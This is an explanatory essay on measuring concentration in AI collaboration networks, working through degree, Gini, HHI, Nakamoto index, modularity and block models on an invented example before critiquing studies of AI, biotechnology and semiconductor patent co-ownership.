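# Does AI innovation concentrate power in a few organisations? The evidence from collaboration networks and what it means for policy

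## What is a collaboration network, and what does it mean to call one concentrated?

A collaboration network is a map of who works with whom. On a map of AI collaboration, each point is an organisation, such as a company, a university or a public laboratory. A line, called a tie, joins two organisations that have a record of working together. For example, they may own a patent jointly, their researchers may have written a paper together, or one may buy computing from the other. Researchers draw these maps because hardly anyone builds AI alone. A company that develops large models may train them on another firm's chips in a third firm's data centres, pay for this with investors' money, and start from methods that a university published.

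If most ties lead to the same few organisations, competition authorities want to know whether those organisations can set the terms on which everyone else takes part. A government may find that its own laboratories and companies depend on partners abroad. People who worry about very powerful AI ask how few organisations will decide what it does, and how carefully anyone will test it first.

### How records become a network

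Researchers build collaboration networks from records kept for other purposes. Patents list their owners because ownership is a legal right. Research papers list each author's institution. Companies announce partnerships and funding rounds so that customers and investors hear of them. Researchers have to choose how to turn these records into a network, and their choices affect how concentrated it looks.

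Patents give the clearest example of a collaboration network. *The hidden structure of innovation networks* (Emer, Gallo and colleagues, 2026) takes patents from 2020 to 2024, selects the 500 owners whose patents were cited most by later patents, and links any two that jointly own at least one patent. This co-ownership network records only whether a link exists, so two companies with one joint patent look the same as two with forty, a limit the paper acknowledges. Networks built from research papers link authors' institutions in much the same way.

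Data on research alliances need more processing. In *Network embeddedness indicates the innovation potential of firms*, Vaccario, Verginer and colleagues (2022) used 21,572 publicly announced alliances among 13,936 firms in many industries between 1984 and 2009. They gave a tie more weight each time the same two firms teamed up again. Where an alliance had more than two members, they joined every member to every other. This convention is reasonable, but a single ten-member alliance then produces 45 ties and gives each member nine partners, some of which it may barely deal with. They also had to clean up company names by hand, and they kept a firm's subsidiaries in different countries as separate points. Separating subsidiaries can instead make a firm look less connected than it is, because a multinational with five national branches can appear as five medium-sized organisations rather than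 one large one.

Deals are the hardest to record. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched the web month by month for news articles, press releases and company blogs about 36 developers of large AI models, then used a language model to extract the relationships from each document. Many of the resulting ties have a direction, from the organisation that supplies chips, money or models to the one that receives them. Private deals leave no public document, so the network omits them. Cen and colleagues also point out that coverage is densest around the 36 developers they started with. Those developers would therefore look fairly central whatever the true pattern was.

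### Three claims in one word

People who call AI "concentrated" may mean any of three things, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

People who call a collaboration network concentrated may mean that a few organisations hold most of the ties. The network can show this directly, at least for the kind of tie it records.

People who call AI concentrated may mean that a few firms hold most of a market. Checking this requires deciding which products compete with one another and then calculating each seller's share of sales. *Guideline 1* of the U.S. Department of Justice's merger guidelines uses this method. The calculation doesn't include joint patents or joint papers.

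Or they may mean that a few developers control the strongest models. The relevant organisations are the frontier developers, which build models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Evidence for this claim has to come from what each developer's models can do, how far behind the next developer is, and who has the chips and data centres to catch up.

One of these claims can hold while another fails. A university could write papers with a hundred partners and sell nothing. A company could train the best model in the world in secret, own all its patents alone, and therefore not appear in a co-ownership network. If five firms of equal size made up a market and never collaborated, they would have no ties, but American regulators would still classify the market as highly concentrated.

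Inferring concentrated power from a concentrated network requires a further argument. Cen and colleagues argue that ties matter for power when they are dependencies, meaning that one organisation relies on another for a scarce input such as computing, data or access to a model. A supply contract could plausibly create such a dependency, but a joint paper is much less likely to, because both sides can walk away once it is published. Even within a single market, concentration is an unreliable sign of power. Adajar, Berndt and Conti (2019), in *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration*, defend the standard concentration index but call its link to market power "equivocal". One of their reasons applies to many digital products. When upfront costs are large and each extra copy costs little to make, a firm may charge far more than that copy costs and still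 only break even.

### The measures, worked on ten organisations

An invented network has N = 10 organisations and L = 9 ties. Two of the organisations, A and B, are tied to each other. A has four other partners, B has four different ones, and those eight have no other ties.

An organisation's **degree** is the number of different partners it has, written kᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is 1 if organisations i and j have a tie and 0 if they do not. A and B each have degree 5, and the other eight organisations have degree 1. The mean degree is 2L/N = 18/10 = 1.8, because each tie adds one to the degree of both organisations it connects. A **hub** is an organisation with far more partners than most others, so its kᵢ is much greater than the mean. There is no fixed threshold, but A and B are clearly hubs.

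**Density** is the share of possible ties that exist, calculated as 2L/(N(N − 1)), which here is 18/90 = 0.2. Low density alone does not show that a network has hubs. Ten organisations in a ring, each with two partners, have a density of 0.22 and no hub.

The arrangement of ties matters too. This one is usually called a **core-periphery structure**, in which a few organisations link to many others that have few links among themselves. According to *Structure and dynamics of core-periphery networks* (2013), the idea dates from the late 1970s, but Borgatti and Everett first defined it formally at the end of the 1990s. In their version, which *A Clarified Typology of Core-Periphery Structure in Networks* (2020) describes as hub-and-spoke, members of the core all have ties to one another (aᵢⱼ = 1) and to some of the periphery, while members of the periphery have none among themselves (aᵢⱼ = 0).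 The ten organisations fit this definition exactly, but real networks never do. *Community-level core-periphery structures in collaboration networks* (2025) notes that researchers have no single accepted definition of a core; some look for several cores in one network.

The **coefficient of variation** measures how unevenly partners are spread. It is the standard deviation of the degrees divided by their mean, σ/k̄, where σ = √(Σᵢ(kᵢ − k̄)²/N). Here σ is 1.6, so the coefficient is 1.6/1.8 = 0.89. Emer and colleagues take a value above 1 as a sign that the average no longer represents the organisations. This is a rule of thumb, and the average can be unrepresentative at lower values too, as in this example, where no organisation has close to 1.8 partners.

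The remaining measures are calculated from each organisation's share of the ties, sᵢ = kᵢ/2L. The denominator is 2L because each tie has two ends. A and B have 5/18 each, or 28%, and each small partner has 1/18, or just under 6%.

The **Nakamoto index** is the smallest number of organisations that together hold at least 51% of all ties. With the shares ranked from largest to smallest, it is the smallest n for which s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≥ 0.51. A and B together have 10/18, or 56%, so the index is 2. The measure comes from the study of blockchains, where it gives the number of participants who would have to collude to command 51% of the computing power and take over the system. Lin, Marchese and colleagues (2021) adapted it to ties in *The Weighted Bitcoin Lightning Network*. Nothing comparable happens when two organisations pass 51% of the joint patents in a field. A and B take part in all nine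 ties, but their joint share is only 56% because each tie is counted once for each of its two ends, and the other end of most of those ties belongs to another organisation. For the same reason, no single organisation can exceed 50%, so the index can never be 1.

A **Lorenz curve** plots the cumulative share of ties against the cumulative share of organisations, ordered from fewest partners to most. After the first j organisations, the curve is at the point (j/N, s₁ + … + sⱼ), with the shares now numbered from the smallest. If all organisations had equal degree, the curve would be a straight diagonal. In the example, the bottom 80% of organisations hold 44% of the ties, so the curve lies below the diagonal and rises steeply over the last two organisations. The **Gini coefficient** is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. It is 0 when all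 organisations have equal shares and near 1 when one has almost everything. An equivalent formula adds up the differences between all pairs: G = ΣᵢΣⱼ|kᵢ − kⱼ| / (2N Σᵢkᵢ). In the example, only pairs of a hub and a small partner differ in degree. There are 16 such pairs, each with a difference of 4, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so G = (2 × 16 × 4)/360 = 128/360 ≈ 0.36.

Finally, the **Herfindahl-Hirschman index**, or HHI, is the sum of the squared shares, HHI = Σᵢsᵢ². Here it is 2 × (5/18)² + 8 × (1/18)² = 0.179. Adajar and colleagues trace the same formula to ecology, where it gives the chance that two animals or plants drawn at random belong to the same species. In a network, it is the chance that two tie-ends drawn at random belong to the same organisation. Its inverse, 1/HHI, is the number of equal-sized organisations that would give the same HHI, here about 5.6.

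American regulators express shares as percentages, which multiplies the index by 10,000. On their scale, the invented network scores 1,790, just below the 1,800 points above which they call a market highly concentrated. The formula works for shares of anything, but regulators set that threshold for shares of sales, so the network's closeness to it is not meaningful.

### What happens when many small newcomers join

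So far the measures roughly agree. Suppose ninety new organisations then join the network and each forms one tie, half of them with A and half with B. Later another nine hundred do the same.

| | 10 organisations | 100 organisations | 1,000 organisations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partners of each hub | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Density | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Mean degree | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.89 | 3.46 | 11.2 |
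| Gini coefficient | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| HHI | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Equal-sized actors (1/HHI) | 5.6 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Nakamoto index | 2 | 3 | 21 |

The network has become more concentrated as measured by the coefficient of variation and the Gini coefficient, but slightly less concentrated as measured by the HHI. However, the number of equal actors that would give the same HHI will never exceed 8, because each hub's share settles at about a quarter.

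The Nakamoto index rises tenfold even though A and B still take part in every tie, so the rise does not reflect a great dispersal of ties. Their joint share has fallen only from 56% to just over 50%, but 19 organisations with one tie each are needed to make up the last percentage point. Lin and colleagues, who studied a fast-growing payment network, reported the index as a percentage of all participants. By that measure, it falls here from 20% to 2.1%, which would mean the network has become far more centralised.

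The Gini coefficient and the HHI disagree because the Gini measures inequality, which is how unevenly a group shares something regardless of its size, while the HHI measures concentration, which also depends on the size of the group. The identity HHI = (CV² + 1)/N, where CV is the coefficient of variation and N is the number of organisations, shows that the index rises with unevenness and falls as organisations are added. In *The Anatomy of Concentration*, Ahern, Kong and Yan (2024) list among the basic requirements for a concentration measure that it should fall when a new firm enters, and they credit the economist Albert Hirschman with recognising that this requirement separates concentration from inequality.

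The economist Johann du Pisanie (2013), in *Concentration measures as an element in testing the structure-conduct-performance paradigm*, shows how badly the Gini coefficient does on this test. If one firm has 95% of sales and another has 5%, the coefficient is 0.45. If the large firm shrinks to 80% and four small ones have 5% each, most economists would say that competition has increased, but the coefficient rises to 0.60. With one firm at 55% and nine at 5% each, it returns to 0.45. The HHI falls across the three markets, from 0.905 to 0.65 to 0.325. Du Pisanie also criticises the "occupancy count", an older name for the Nakamoto index, because it uses only one point on the curve of cumulative shares. He wants researchers to disregard or redo studies that relied on either measure. That is fair when the question is how many alternatives a customer or partner has, but it seems too harsh when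 the question is about inequality.

In real data too, the choice of measure can determine whether concentration appears to rise or fall. Ahern and colleagues measured how concentrated employment was in the average narrowly defined American industry. By the inverse of the HHI, the figure fell from the equivalent of 46.8 equal-sized firms in 1990 to only about 30 by 2020, a marked rise in concentration. When they gave equal weight to the number of firms and the evenness of their shares, the figure rose from 649.9 to 693.2 over the same period, a slight fall in concentration.

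The measured concentration of a network depends as much on which organisations are sampled as on the formula. A sample of only the 500 most-cited patent owners leaves out many small organisations like those that changed the figures in the table, while a sample of all patent owners includes thousands of them. Two studies of the same industry can therefore report quite different Gini coefficients or Nakamoto indices even if their data on collaborations don't conflict.

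## How can researchers tell a core and periphery from ordinary clusters?

The Gini coefficient, the HHI and the Nakamoto index are calculated from the number of partners each organisation has, regardless of who those partners are. They therefore can't distinguish a network with one centre from a network of several separate circles, each with its own leader. The difference matters for any argument about power, because the leaders of separate circles might have no importance outside them, whereas a single core would connect everyone through the same few organisations.

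To see which pattern a network has, researchers divide the organisations into groups, which can be of two kinds. A cluster, or community, is a set of organisations that work mostly with one another. A core or a periphery is a set of organisations in similar positions in the network. *Hierarchical core-periphery structure in networks* (2023) distinguishes community structure, which concerns groups or types of members, from core-periphery structure, which concerns their roles and centrality. Members of a periphery may have no ties to each other, so a method that looks for clusters will not find them.

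### Modularity: more ties than chance predicts

The usual way to find clusters is to choose the division with the highest **modularity**, defined as

Q = (1/2L) Σᵢⱼ (aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2L) δ(gᵢ, gⱼ).

As before, L is the number of ties, kᵢ is the degree of organisation i, and aᵢⱼ shows whether i and j have a tie. gᵢ is the group that organisation i belongs to, and δ is 1 when i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise, so only pairs within a group count.

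The term kᵢkⱼ/2L is what chance predicts. Imagine cutting every tie in half and rejoining the loose ends at random. Organisation i has kᵢ ends, and each has a chance of about kⱼ/2L of meeting one of j's. Modularity is therefore high when groups contain more ties than this shuffling would produce. Adding up the pairs group by group gives a form that is easier to use:

Q = Σᵣ [Lᵣᵣ/L − (Dᵣ/2L)²],

where Lᵣᵣ is the number of ties inside group r and Dᵣ is the sum of its members' degrees.

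The ten invented organisations have nine ties, so 2L is 18. One natural division puts each hub, A or B, with its own four small partners, making two stars. Each star has 4 internal ties and a degree sum of 5 + 4 = 9, so

Q = 2 × [4/9 − (9/18)²] = 2 × (0.444 − 0.25) = 0.39.

No other division of this network scores higher. The alternative is to put the two hubs in a core and the eight small partners in a periphery. The core has 1 internal tie, between A and B, and a degree sum of 10; the periphery has no internal ties and a degree sum of 8. Then

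Q = 1/9 − (10/18)² + 0 − (8/18)² = 0.111 − 0.309 − 0.198 = −0.40.

That is worse than leaving the network undivided, which always scores 0. A researcher who relied on modularity would report two clusters and no core.

### The block model: members that connect in the same way

The **stochastic block model** assumes that each organisation belongs to one of B groups and that the chance of a tie between two organisations depends only on their groups. That chance doesn't have to be highest within a group, so the model can describe both ordinary clusters and a core and periphery. In ordinary clusters, ties are likely within each group and unlikely between groups. *Identification of core-periphery structure in networks* (2014) defines a core and periphery as two groups in which ties are most likely within the core, less likely between the core and the periphery, and least likely within the periphery.

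To fit the model, a researcher proposes a division and counts, for each pair of groups r and s, the possible ties Vᵣₛ and the actual ties Lᵣₛ. The best estimate of the chance of a tie is the share that exist, pᵣₛ = Lᵣₛ/Vᵣₛ. The likelihood P is the probability that a network with these chances would have exactly the observed ties. In logarithms,

ln P = Σ [Lᵣₛ ln pᵣₛ + (Vᵣₛ − Lᵣₛ) ln(1 − pᵣₛ)],

summed over every pair of groups, including each group with itself. When a chance is exactly 0 or 1, its term is zero, because the model then predicts those ties perfectly.

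Likelihood alone is a poor guide, since splitting groups further never makes the fit worse. The **Bayesian Information Criterion**, or BIC, adds a penalty for each extra number the model has to estimate:

BIC = −2 ln P + m ln V.

A lower score is better. In the version Emer and colleagues use, V is the number of possible ties in the whole network, N(N − 1)/2, and m is the number of estimated chances, B(B + 1)/2. For ten organisations, V is 45 and ln V is 3.81, so each estimated chance adds 3.81 points to the score.

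With a single group, 9 of 45 possible ties exist, so p = 0.2. Then ln P = 9 ln 0.2 + 36 ln 0.8 = −22.52, and BIC = 45.04 + 3.81 = 48.8.

In the two-star network, each star has 4 of its 10 possible ties, and 1 of the 25 possible ties between the stars exists. So ln P = 2 × (4 ln 0.4 + 6 ln 0.6) + ln 0.04 + 24 ln 0.96 = −17.66. There are three probabilities to estimate, so BIC = 35.32 + 11.42 = 46.7.

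With a core and periphery, the only possible tie within the core exists and none of the 28 possible ties within the periphery do, so both groups contribute zero to ln P. Between the groups, 8 of the 16 possible ties exist, so ln P = 16 ln 0.5 = −11.09, and BIC = 22.18 + 11.42 = 33.6.

| Division | Modularity | Misfit (−2 ln P) | Penalty | BIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One group | 0 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 48.8 |
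| Two stars | 0.39 | 35.3 | 11.4 | 46.7 |
| Core and periphery | −0.40 | 22.2 | 11.4 | 33.6 |
| Four groups: A, B, A's partners, B's partners | −0.25 | 0 | 38.1 | 38.1 |

In the last row, four groups reproduce the network perfectly, but the penalty for estimating ten chances makes the BIC higher than for a core and periphery.

So the two methods give opposite answers from the same nine ties, and both calculations are correct. Modularity groups A's partners with A because they work with A. The block model groups them with B's partners because each of the eight is tied only to a hub.

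Modularity maximisation and block models are closely related. Newman (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, proved that maximising a generalised form of modularity, with an adjustable preference for large or small groups, is equivalent to fitting a special block model in which all groups have statistically similar properties. A core and a periphery have different properties, so anyone who uses modularity has in effect ruled out that structure before looking at the data.

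### Modularity's other faults

Modularity has serious problems even for finding clusters. Ten organisations in a ring, each tied to its two neighbours, have no clusters, since every position is identical. Yet cutting the ring into arcs of three, three and four gives Q = 7/10 − (0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.36, nearly as much as the two stars. Rotating the cuts gives ten different divisions with the same score.

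Larger networks have the same two problems. Emer and colleagues point out that random networks can reach fairly high modularity, depending on their size and average degree. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (2009) showed that in networks with real clusters, the best division is typically hard to find among an exponential number of quite different divisions with high scores. Two runs of the same software could therefore return different divisions with almost the same Q.

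The block model does better on the ring, though not perfectly. It rejects the three arcs because their BIC is 58.8, against 51.5 for a single group (lower is better). But BIC falls to 45.1 if every second organisation goes into one group and the rest into another, because neighbours then never share a group. This pattern is real, but I doubt many readers of an innovation study would be interested in it.

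Modularity can also miss small clusters. Merging groups r and s changes Q by Lᵣₛ/L − DᵣDₛ/2L². For the two stars this is 1/9 − 81/162 = −0.39, so keeping them separate gives a higher Q. If the same two stars are part of a larger network with 32 more ties, none of them touching the stars, L is 41 and the change becomes slightly positive. Maximising Q then merges the stars, although their own ties are the same as before. Patent networks have hundreds of ties, so fairly distinct groups can be merged in this way.

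Some versions of modularity let the researcher adjust the preferred group size. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) found that these versions still tend to merge small clusters and break up large ones, and it seems basically impossible to avoid both at once.

### Degree correction: allowing for hubs

The plain block model treats all members of a group as equivalent. *Consistency of community detection in networks under degree-corrected stochastic block models* (2011) notes that the model therefore cannot represent a hub at the centre of a cluster. If one member has fifty partners and the others have two, the model fits better with the hub in a different group.

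Karrer and Newman (2010), in *Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks*, showed that this can mislead badly. One of their examples was a network of friendships among 34 members of an American university karate club that had split into two factions. The plain model, set to find two groups, divided the members by popularity rather than by faction. In a network of 1,222 political blogs, it again separated the well connected from the rest, and the groups barely matched the divide between liberal and conservative blogs.

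Their remedy, **degree correction**, gives each organisation its own number for how readily it forms ties. In Emer and colleagues' version the chance of a tie between i, in group r, and j, in group s, is

pᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼχᵣₛ / (1 + xᵢxⱼχᵣₛ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ belong to the two organisations and χᵣₛ to their groups. The fitted model reproduces every organisation's expected number of partners, so the groups only have to account for what degrees leave unexplained. With this correction, Karrer and Newman recovered the karate club's factions with one member misplaced, and a division of the blogs close to the political one.

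On the ten organisations, the correction puts the hubs back with their partners. Two organisations with five partners each and eight with one can be connected in only one way, with the hubs tied to each other and each small partner tied to one hub. The degrees therefore already imply a core and a periphery, but not which hub each small partner is tied to, which is explained by dividing the network into two stars.

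The BIC reflects this, and every model has ten extra numbers to estimate. The misfit is 22.2 with either a single group or a core and periphery, so the core-periphery division only adds a penalty. With two stars the misfit is zero. The BIC is 64.1 for one group, 71.7 for a core and periphery and 49.5 for two stars.

That doesn't settle which answer is right, because the plain model's core and periphery still has a lower BIC, at 33.6, than any of the corrected divisions. BIC penalises the corrected model for its ten extra numbers, and that penalty is large for a network of ten organisations. *Model Selection for Degree-corrected Block Models* (2012) treats the choice between the plain and corrected models as a statistical problem, since researchers often don't know enough about a field to choose on that basis.

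The result also depends on the exact form of the correction. Karrer and Newman's original version keeps the mathematics simple by allowing several ties between the same two organisations and ties from an organisation to itself. The resulting error shrinks as the network grows, but this network has only ten organisations. Under their formula, a core and periphery scores slightly better than two stars (−44.7 against −45.8, where higher is better).

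The correction can work on real data as it does on the two stars. When Emer and colleagues mapped 300 AI inventors, the plain model put hubs in small groups of their own, apart from their partners, whereas the corrected model grouped hubs with their partners.

### Is a core more than a list of hubs?

If degrees alone can produce a core, "core" may mean only "the organisations with the most partners". Kojaku and Masuda (2017), in *Core-periphery structure requires something else in the network*, proved that this is the case when there are only two groups and researchers model chance by shuffling the ties while keeping every organisation's degree.

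The proof is short. Shuffling leaves the number of tie-ends in each group unchanged. If the core has more internal ties than expected, it has fewer ends left for the periphery. The periphery must then use its spare ends internally, so it too has more internal ties than expected. Writing m₁₁ and m₂₂ for the tie-ends that stay within the core and the periphery, and E for the average after shuffling,

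m₁₁ − E[m₁₁] = m₂₂ − E[m₂₂].

It is therefore impossible for the core to have more internal ties than expected while the periphery has fewer than expected. In the karate club, the supposed core found by the standard algorithm has 5 internal ties, but shuffling the ties while keeping each member's total would give about 13. The periphery has 19 internal ties instead of about 27, and 54 ties run between the groups instead of about 38.

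Adding a third group of nodes removes this obstacle. Kojaku and Masuda show that a network can then have a core and periphery alongside a separate cluster, or two cores that share one periphery. This suits innovation networks, which seem more likely to have several local hubs than one global core.

*Identification of core-periphery structure in networks* argues that core members normally have more partners than peripheral ones, so a method that uses this fact is working as it should. This objection to correcting for degree seems right to me when the question is who holds most of the ties. If two companies take part in every joint patent, that concentration is a concern even if their degrees predict it. The correction matters for claims that hubs favour one another or that the network has a hierarchy beyond the unequal number of partners.

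That claim needs a test, because the common algorithms find a core in any network, even a random one. Yanchenko, Sengupta and Mukherjee (2025) devised such a test in *Statistical inference for core-periphery structures*. It requires ties to be denser within the core than between core and periphery, and denser between core and periphery than within the periphery. All thirteen real networks they tested resembled a core and periphery more than a purely random network would, but only seven passed the full test against that benchmark. Only four passed when the benchmark also accounted for the number of ties each node has. The one collaboration network in the sample, from the DBLP computer-science bibliography, failed at the first stage because the ties within its core were not dense enough.

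Yanchenko and colleagues leave open whether real core-periphery structures are rare or the benchmark that accounts for each node's number of links is too strict. Either way, a map with a few large dots in the middle is weak evidence of a core. The ten invented organisations are too few for the test to work.

### How much do two divisions agree?

Since methods disagree, researchers report how similar their divisions are. The **Jaccard index** compares pairs of organisations:

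J = (pairs together in both divisions) / (pairs together in at least one).

J ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two divisions are identical. Dividing the network into two stars places 20 pairs in the same group, and dividing it into a core and periphery places 29. Both divisions group the same 12 pairs, each made up of two small partners of the same hub. So J = 12/(20 + 29 − 12) = 12/37 = 0.32.

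**Normalised mutual information**, or NMI, measures how much knowing an organisation's group in one division helps to guess its group in the other:

NMI = 2 MI / (H₁ + H₂).

H₁ and H₂ measure the uncertainty about which group an organisation belongs to in each division. Each is calculated as H = −Σ fᵣ ln fᵣ, where fᵣ is the share of organisations in group r. The shared information is MI = Σ hᵣₛ ln(hᵣₛ/(fᵣfₛ)), where hᵣₛ is the share of organisations in group r of the first division and group s of the second. NMI is 1 for identical divisions and 0 for unrelated ones.

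Each star contains one hub and four small partners, so knowing which star an organisation is in does not help predict whether it belongs to the core. Every hᵣₛ therefore equals fᵣfₛ, which makes every logarithm zero and NMI exactly 0. The Jaccard index is still 0.32, because any two divisions with large groups will put some of the same pairs together. A Jaccard index of 0.3 can occur without any real agreement.

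NMI is most informative when the true groups are known. Karrer and Newman's corrected model scored 0.72 against the political blogs' known leanings, and the plain model scored 0.0001. Nobody has a list of true groups for patents, so researchers can only compare methods with each other. Emer and colleagues tried three methods on AI patent owners, and the Jaccard index between two methods ranged from 0.29 to 0.62, depending on the pair and the sample size.

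They also compared their degree-corrected results with those from another software package, which fits a similar model with a different penalty for complexity. For AI patent owners, the package found 12 groups compared with their 9, and the NMI was only 0.46. They suspect that the package groups together small partners that belong to different hubs. They may be right, but Karrer and Newman's formula does the same on the ten organisations, where the result is hard to call wrong. High agreement wouldn't prove much either, since two methods can share a bias.

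### What the groups cannot show

All of these calculations treat a tie as the same for both organisations. If a small laboratory's only joint patent is with A, the calculations place the laboratory in the periphery, whether it needs A's money or A needs its invention. Statisticians have had block models for directed ties since 1987, according to *Mixture Models and Networks* (2020), but joint ownership of a patent has no direction for these models to use.

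Researchers also learn little from the groups about how much any tie matters. If the chance of a tie between core and periphery is 0.5, half the possible ties exist, but each could be a minor joint filing or the partner's entire business. Emer and colleagues suggest weighting ties by repeated collaboration, which would help, although a partner can be indispensable after a single project.

A division also doesn't show why a hub became one. A may have attracted partners with good technology, or developed good technology with their help. It may simply co-own patents with its own subsidiaries. Hubs may also attract newcomers because they are already hubs, but Emer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify this process from a single network that combines five years of patents.

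## Are AI patents organised around a few hubs, and do patents show who leads in AI?

The co-ownership network of AI patents has hubs, but so do most collaboration networks. We need to compare AI with other industries to tell whether its hubs are unusually dominant. Emer and colleagues built networks for AI, biotechnology and semiconductors using the same rules. Each network covers the 500 patent owners with the most forward citations (citations from later patents).

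### AI beside biotechnology and semiconductors

| | AI | Biotechnology | Semiconductors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ties | 923 | 888 | 870 |
| Mean number of partners | 3.69 | 3.55 | 3.48 |
| Median number of partners | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coefficient of variation | 1.99 | 2.70 | 1.43 |
| Nakamoto index | 52 | 49 | 82 |
| Equal-sized actors (1/HHI) | 101 | 60 | 164 |

The last row follows from the coefficient of variation and the number of owners. The other figures are Emer and colleagues' own.

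All three networks are sparse, each with fewer than 1% of its possible ties. In AI, the 52 best-connected owners have about 18 partners each on average, and the other 448 have about two. The ties are unevenly spread, but 52 organisations are more than a handful, and together they hold only half the ties. By the HHI, the ties are about as concentrated as if 100 organisations held equal shares.

As with the invented hubs, the 52 owners hold half the tie-ends but could take part in far more than half of the 923 ties. They take part in about half if they mostly share patents with one another, and in nearly all if they mostly share them with small owners. Emer and colleagues describe the network as tree-like, with a few hubs linking owners that otherwise have few partners, so the true figure is probably closer to all of the ties than to half.

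Biotechnology is more hub-dominated than AI at every sample size the researchers tried. With 300 owners, the coefficient of variation is 2.82 for biotechnology and 1.60 for AI; with 700, it is 2.88 and 2.04. The Nakamoto indices are much closer, at 34 for biotechnology and 35 for AI with 300 owners, and 71 and 76 with 700, which suggests that the difference comes from biotechnology's very largest hubs. This network is therefore not evidence that AI is exceptionally concentrated.

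Semiconductors have the most evenly spread ties of the three. Yet very few companies can manufacture the most advanced chips, and most people who worry about concentration in technology would rank that market among their main concerns. Joint patents don't reflect market power in that industry, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to reflect it better in AI.

Emer and colleagues also tested whether the distribution of partners was closer to a power law, in which extremely large hubs are relatively common, or a lognormal distribution, in which they are rarer. The lognormal fitted better in every network, but it didn't always fit well. For AI owners, it passed the goodness-of-fit test in the sample of 500 (p = 0.18) but failed in the samples of 300 and 700 (p = 0.002 and below 0.001). The researchers describe the fit for AI as robust, but the results in their own table contradict this.

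Individual inventors are less dependent on hubs than organisations are. The 500 most-cited AI inventors have 2,252 ties among them, with a coefficient of variation of 0.93 and a Nakamoto index of 119. Part of the difference arises because a large company accumulates the outside partners of all its teams, while each inventor has only their own. Even so, concentration is greater among the owners of AI inventions than among the inventors.

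### Several national circles

Emer and colleagues fitted the plain block model, which groups AI patent owners by their pattern of ties, and found twelve groups. They then read the names in the largest groups to see what the members had in common. One group consists of digital companies in Guangdong, the southern Chinese province where Huawei has its headquarters. Another covers Korean industry, and a third centres on State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of China's electricity network. A fourth is a transnational group of universities and companies.

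The paper names Huawei, Samsung and KAIST as hubs and calls all three "conglomerates", but KAIST is a Korean public university. A university that shares patents with many companies may have very little control over those companies, so being a hub does not necessarily mean having corporate power.

Modularity clustering divides the AI patent owners into nine clusters, and about 850 of the 923 ties (92%) are inside a cluster, or 11.6 for every tie between clusters. The share inside clusters is 76% with 300 owners and 83% with 700. This method is biased towards such separation, but the degree-corrected block model, which is not, also puts 88% of the ties inside its nine groups.

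Within a circle, the partners of a hub seldom share patents with each other. The usual measure is the clustering coefficient,

cᵢ = 2tᵢ / (kᵢ(kᵢ − 1)),

where kᵢ is the number of partners of organisation i and tᵢ is the number of pairs among them that also have a tie. It is 1 if all of i's partners work with each other and 0 if none do. In the organisation networks it tends to fall as the number of partners rises. The two invented stars have the same pattern.

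AI patents therefore have several local cores, which weakens the claim that AI invention runs through a few organisations worldwide. Concentration may still matter locally. Huawei, for example, may be hard for a small firm in Guangdong to avoid even if it is irrelevant to a Korean carmaker.

The boundaries of the groups are much less certain than the broad national pattern. For the plain model, Emer and colleagues' second software package found eleven groups of AI owners, which agree only weakly with the original twelve (normalised mutual information 0.49, Jaccard index 0.26). For AI inventors, the two sets of groups agree more closely (0.87 and 0.55). The share of ties that stay inside the plain model's groups also changes with the sample, from 33% with 300 owners to 78% with 500 and 47% with 700. This is hard to reconcile with Emer and colleagues' statement that their results are stable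 across sample sizes.

Under the degree-corrected model, the modularity clusters have a BIC of 10,803 and the best division found has a BIC of 10,787 (lower is better). The two divisions agree on only about half of the pairs that at least one of them groups together, yet there is little reason in the network data to prefer one. Chinese and Korean owners form separate blocks under every method. The group assigned to any particular company is unreliable, and outsiders can't check it because the patent data come from ORBIS, a commercial database whose licence prevents the researchers from sharing the data.

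### The missing American hubs

None of the three named AI hubs is American, though American companies own many AI patents. *Owning the Intelligence* (Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues, 2025) counted AI patents granted worldwide between 2010 and 2023. IBM had the most, with 9,138, about twice as many as the Chinese internet company Tencent, which came second. Google and Microsoft were fifth and sixth.

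The most likely explanation is that these companies own their patents alone. American law lets each joint owner use and license an invention without the others' consent, so companies have good reason to avoid joint ownership. A company can instead hire a university's researchers, pay for the work by contract or buy the start-up that did it. None of these arrangements creates a tie in a co-ownership network. The network therefore partly reflects legal custom, and it will make countries where joint filing is common look more collaborative and more hub-dominated than countries where it is rare.

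Joint owners may also belong to the same corporate group. Emer and colleagues report that their biotechnology groups separate the production, research and regulatory divisions of the same conglomerates, so at least some of their 500 "organisations" are parts of one company. The same could happen in AI with State Grid, which operates through many regional subsidiaries. Santarlasci and colleagues used the same database, and their list of the twenty largest owners includes two companies belonging to the search firm Baidu, with 4,372 and 1,940 patents. Counting them together would move Baidu from third place to second.

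If the two Baidu companies share a patent, the network counts it as a collaboration, though an outsider would see one firm. Merging them would remove that tie but also combine their outside partners. Counting subsidiaries separately could therefore make the network look either more or less concentrated than it is. Only a version that assigns every subsidiary to its parent would show which. ORBIS has the ownership data for this, and Santarlasci and colleagues used them to identify parent companies, though not to map joint ownership.

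### Citations across groups

AI does stand out in how unevenly citations are spread across groups. Emer and colleagues added up the forward citations each group received and drew a Lorenz curve of the totals. Among the organisation networks, AI had the steepest curve, followed by biotechnology and semiconductors. The researchers conclude that a few alliances of companies and universities attract a disproportionate share of the influence in AI. Inventor networks were even more unequal in all three industries.

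The curve for AI owners has only nine or twelve points, depending on how the researchers grouped the owners, so moving one heavily cited company to another group could change it noticeably. The groups also differ in size, which can create apparent inequality even when all owners have equal citations. For example, if all 500 owners had the same number of citations, and one group had 180 members while eight others had 40 each, the large group would collect 36% of the citations and the Gini coefficient would be 0.25. Plotting individual owners instead of groups would avoid this problem and would be easy to do with the same data.

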